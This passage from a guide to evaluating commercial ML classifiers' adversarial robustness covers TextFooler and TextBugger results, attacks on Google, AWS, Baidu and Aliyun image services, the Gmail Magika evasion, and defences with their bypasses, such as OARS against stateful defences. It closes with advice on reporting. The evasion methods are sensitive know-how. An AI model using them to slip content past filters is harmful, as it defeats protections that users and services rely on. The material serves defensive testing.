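For text, a team can sometimes get a guarantee by testing every variant. If the service correctly labels all 200 one-word variants of the 20-word message in the earlier example, no one-word change from that list can fool it. For 460 messages of this length, the check takes 92,000 queries, the same as the maximum for TextFooler in October. The guarantee holds even if some substitutes on the list are unsuitable, because a message that withstands all 200 changes also withstands the suitable ones. But it lasts only as long as the vendor doesn't change the model and the service answers consistently. It is also hard to extend. Allowing up to two changed words gives each message 19,200 variants, and the check then takes 8.8 million queries.

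Chistyakova and Pautov work on the opposite problem of guaranteeing that an attack succeeds. Their method trains a surrogate to copy the target's outputs near one image and then attacks the surrogate. If the result doesn't fool the target, the method adds the target's output to the training data and searches a smaller region. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the surrogate, this finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. Those assumptions can't all hold for an image that has no adversarial example, so a failed run does not certify robustness.

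### Attacks on commercial services

Researchers have attacked several live services, and those results are better evidence about a vendor's product than tests on laboratory models. *TextBugger* (2018), an early example, ranks words much as TextFooler does and then splits, misspells or replaces them, as in "aw ful" for "awful" or "fo0lish" for "foolish". On long IMDB film reviews, its success rate against ten sentiment classifiers, including services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, ranged from 65.7% to 100%. Against five detectors of abusive comments, two of which the researchers had trained, it ranged from 58.2% to 82.1%.

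Most of these successes seem valid, because crowd workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and to 95.5% of unaltered ones. The attack results are dated, since vendors have had eight years to replace the models, but they show that large companies once sold classifiers that could misclassify a text because of a few typos.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested cloud image classification services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). They altered 200 photographs from ten ImageNet categories in 180 ways each, using different combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack, to make 36,000 altered images. They then did the same with 200 portraits, which three of the services had to label as male or female.

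Deciding what counts as an error was difficult, because each service returns several labels from its own list. One gave "sports" a higher score than "baseball" for a picture of a baseball. The researchers therefore wrote a list of acceptable labels for each category and ignored labels with low confidence. An altered image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label was left. The first column of figures is an average over all the attacks on ResNet surrogates:

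| Service | Misclassified, average over attacks | Misclassified, random noise | Surrogate's wrong label also appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% | 9.7% |

To make the random noise, the researchers moved every colour value up or down by 0.1 and redrew the noise until it fooled a local surrogate or 1,000 tries had failed. This method used no gradients, yet it did better than many gradient-based attacks. The 0.1 change was about three times the usual limit of 8/255.

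In the main tests, the fast gradient sign method fooled the services more often than PGD did, although PGD is much stronger when the tester has the target's weights. A team can't assume that the attack that works best on its local model also works best on the vendor's.

The services also ranked differently on different tasks. Aliyun did well on objects, but it labelled women as men more often than the other two services in the portrait test. A vendor's good score on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another. Mao and colleagues advise readers not to rank the services by these results.

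*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Gmail's malware filter, carried out with Google's permission. Gmail first scans an attachment for known malware signatures. File-type detectors, including a neural network called Magika, then identify the file as a PDF, a Windows program or something else, and Gmail sends it to a specialised scanner for that type. The researchers attacked Magika rather than the scanners, altering files so that it misidentified their type and Gmail sent them to the wrong scanner.

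Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used, so the researchers had white-box access to part of a live system. They fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file, and showed as a proof of concept that such a file could pass the whole filter. The 90% is the success rate against Magika, not the share of malware that would reach an inbox. Google has since deployed a more robust version, and a well-resourced attacker now has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

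A team that tested only the malware scanners would have missed this weakness. The complaint service may have a similar component, such as a language detector that sends messages to different models. This is another reason to attack the service through its normal interface.

The Gmail study also shows why a small perturbation limit can be the wrong choice. A malware file doesn't have to look convincing to a person, and it does the same harm whether 10 or 1,000 of its bytes have changed. Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes to compare how difficult the attacks are, but they say that a real attacker has no reason to keep the number low.

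### Defences around the classifier

Vendors can put other defences around a classifier, and these change both the attacker's costs and the team's score. A spelling corrector is a simple example. *TextBugger* reports what happened on IMDB reviews when Microsoft's spelling service corrected the altered texts first:

| Classifier | Attack success | With spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 70.1% | 22.2% |
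| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100.0% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 100.0% | 20.8% |
| fastText (local model) | 85.4% | 21.1% |

The researchers appear to have corrected texts that the attack had already produced, without rerunning the attack with the corrector in place, so the second column probably overstates the protection. The corrector fixed fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, and an attacker who knew about the corrector could use more word substitutions.

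Image services often compress uploads as JPEG files, which can remove the faint noise an attack adds. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured this obstacle and two others, automatic detection and human inspection. They attacked their own model, which returned scores, not a live service. They used four attacks, including their own, ECLIPSE, to make the model label cats as dogs, with 150 images per attack.

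| Attack | Lost less than 0.3 of confidence after JPEG | Lost less than 0.05 | Automatic detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Survey answers of "unaltered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.3% | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 26.7% | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.7% | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |

The paper's conclusion describes the 89% as adversarial success, which is too generous. ECLIPSE stops searching once the score for "dog" passes 0.5, and compression then lowered the median image's score by 0.15. Many of the 89% must have dropped back below 0.5. The stricter figure of 18.7% is a better guide, and by that measure ECLIPSE is only slightly ahead of Square Attack.

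The survey of 127 people used a limit of 0.05, about 13/255, and even at that size, respondents called Square Attack's changes very visible in more than half of their answers. That would matter if a person looked at the photographs, but it might not in a fully automatic process.

Rate limits slow the team's search far more than an attacker's. The October run used about 58,000 queries for the whole test set, or roughly 126 per message that TextFooler attacked. If the vendor allowed 1,000 requests per account per day, the team would need 59 days. A dealer with an account could work on seven messages a day, but needs only one. Rate limits also don't stop messages that somebody prepared elsewhere. Texts that *TextBugger* built on simple local models fooled commercial sentiment services between about 15% and 40% of the time, with no search on the service.

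Some services keep a record of recent queries and reject new ones that closely resemble them. This hampers TextFooler, which sends dozens of versions of the same sentence. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), such defences, including Blacklight and PIHA, had stopped the best black-box attacks of the time. But Panebianco and colleagues credit the same paper with OARS, an attack method that gets around them. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts or search on a surrogate model.

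If the vendor blocked an account after 50 near-identical messages in an hour, most of TextFooler's attacks would end early, and accuracy under attack might rise from 55% to 85% without any change to the classifier. That 85% would apply only to TextFooler run from a single account. In the tests by Guo and colleagues described earlier, label-only attacks with looser limits on meaning succeeded far more often than TextFooler when queries were scarce, so a cap that stops TextFooler may hardly affect other attacks.

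The team should therefore ask the vendor which defences are active on its test account. If the vendor agrees to switch off query limits and similarity checks, the team can run the attack once without them, to measure the classifier, and once with all defences on, to measure the service that customers use. It should report the two scores separately. Spelling correction and image compression should stay on in both runs, because they apply to every message and photograph, including an attacker's.

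### Do real attackers work this way?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at companies such as Meta and Norton, argue that the attacks in research papers differ from what adversaries do. They cite abundant evidence that actual attackers rely on simple tactics. Part of their analysis covers entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, but the contestants weren't criminals and may have behaved differently from real attackers.

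Researchers who study network intrusion make the same argument. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point and explains that an intruder can't see the detector's gradients, normally can't send it test queries, and can't freely change the measurements it reads because they depend on each other. The paper considers blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack.

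*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raises an older, broader objection that it is unclear how the usual research test, which counts the altered inputs a model still gets right, applies to deployed systems. It also notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

The documented incidents mostly support Apruzzese and colleagues. In the phishing case described earlier, real attackers evaded the detector with simple image edits. Researchers carried out the more sophisticated evasions in this literature, against Proofpoint's email filter and Gmail. Nasr and colleagues accept that there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradient attacks to cause harm in a production system. They think this is because such an attack is rarely the easiest way to reach the goal.

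But this record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful evasion may leave no trace. If a dealer's altered complaint had slipped past the service last year, nobody would have reported it. The arguments about intrusion detectors also don't apply to a service that anyone can rent and query. TextFooler computes no gradients and needs only the scores that every customer of the vendor can see.

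For Gmail, the research attack was probably easier than hiding what a malicious program does, which takes a lot of skilled work. The research attack changed 13 bytes, using a published method and a model that Google had made public. The same comparison is useful for any classifier. At the invented price of $1 per thousand requests, 126 queries cost a dealer about 13 cents, and the toolkit is free. If the attack works at that price, the company should take the result as a warning, even if no dealer has tried it yet.

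A good score is much less reassuring, because unsophisticated attackers don't keep to the team's perturbation limit. A simple extra test is to give a few colleagues 20 complaints each and ask them to rewrite them so that the service misses them but a reader still recognises the grievance. They don't need a toolkit or any knowledge of the model. If they succeed often, the dealer probably will too, regardless of the TextFooler score.

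### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, protective measures must address adversarial examples, data poisoning and other attacks. The article doesn't set a minimum score or specify a toolkit, attack or perturbation limit.

The duty falls mainly on the system's provider, here the vendor. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but not sorting ordinary customer messages, so the loan model in the earlier example would probably count as high-risk.

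The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Providers that follow the official European standards for the Act can presume they comply with the requirements those standards cover. A future standard could therefore prescribe particular robustness tests.

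The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is useful for naming the type of attack and the level of access in a report, but it is voluntary guidance that no organisation can pass or fail.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. These prove properties of a network, so they are closer to certified robustness than to an attack. Most of them need details of the network that a vendor's customer doesn't have.

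None of these texts treats a toolkit score as proof of robustness. A provider can include one in its evidence, but a score from a weak attack is weak evidence. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certification may be invalid if it relies on an evaluation done with flawed tools. A vendor that offers a certificate should be able to say which attack, limit and software version produced the result.

### What the team can write in a report

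A claim about robustness should name the attack, the perturbation limit, the query budget, the access and the date. These examples use the complaint service's figures:

| Unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| "The service is 69% secure." | "In October 2026, the service withstood TextFooler on at most about 69% of 500 messages, with up to one word in five changed and 200 queries per message." |
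| "Attackers can't fool the service on the other messages." | "This attack found no valid error on them. A different attack might." |
| "Only an insider could do this." | "The attack used scores that any customer of the vendor can see." |
| "The vendor's new model is less secure." | "Under the same attack, unreviewed accuracy fell from 55.2% to 50.2% between October and January. We are repeating the test." |
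| "The spelling corrector stops typo attacks." | "With the corrector on, DeepWordBug caused fewer errors. We did not test an attack designed to get past it." |
| "The loan model complies with Article 15." | "We attacked the loan model, and the results are part of our evidence on robustness." |

Managers also need to know what was left out and what to do next. A summary for them could read:

> We tested the complaint classifier on 500 of our own messages, and it labelled 460 correctly. An automated attack that swaps words for near-synonyms then made it mislabel 184 of those. Our reviewers read 100 of the altered messages, and we estimate that about 114 of the 184 still deserved their original label. Under this attack, the classifier correctly labelled at most about 69% of the 500 messages. We did not test added sentences, other languages or attachments. We recommend that staff read a random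 sample of the messages labelled "not complaint" every week, because this would also catch complaints that the classifier misses without any attack.

The team should send the vendor the settings from the run record and a few altered messages that the reviewers accepted, such as "The replacement component arrived busted", with the date and score for each, so that the vendor's engineers can reproduce the errors. If the vendor replies with its own robustness score, the team should ask for the attack, limit, access and test data behind it before comparing it with the 69%.
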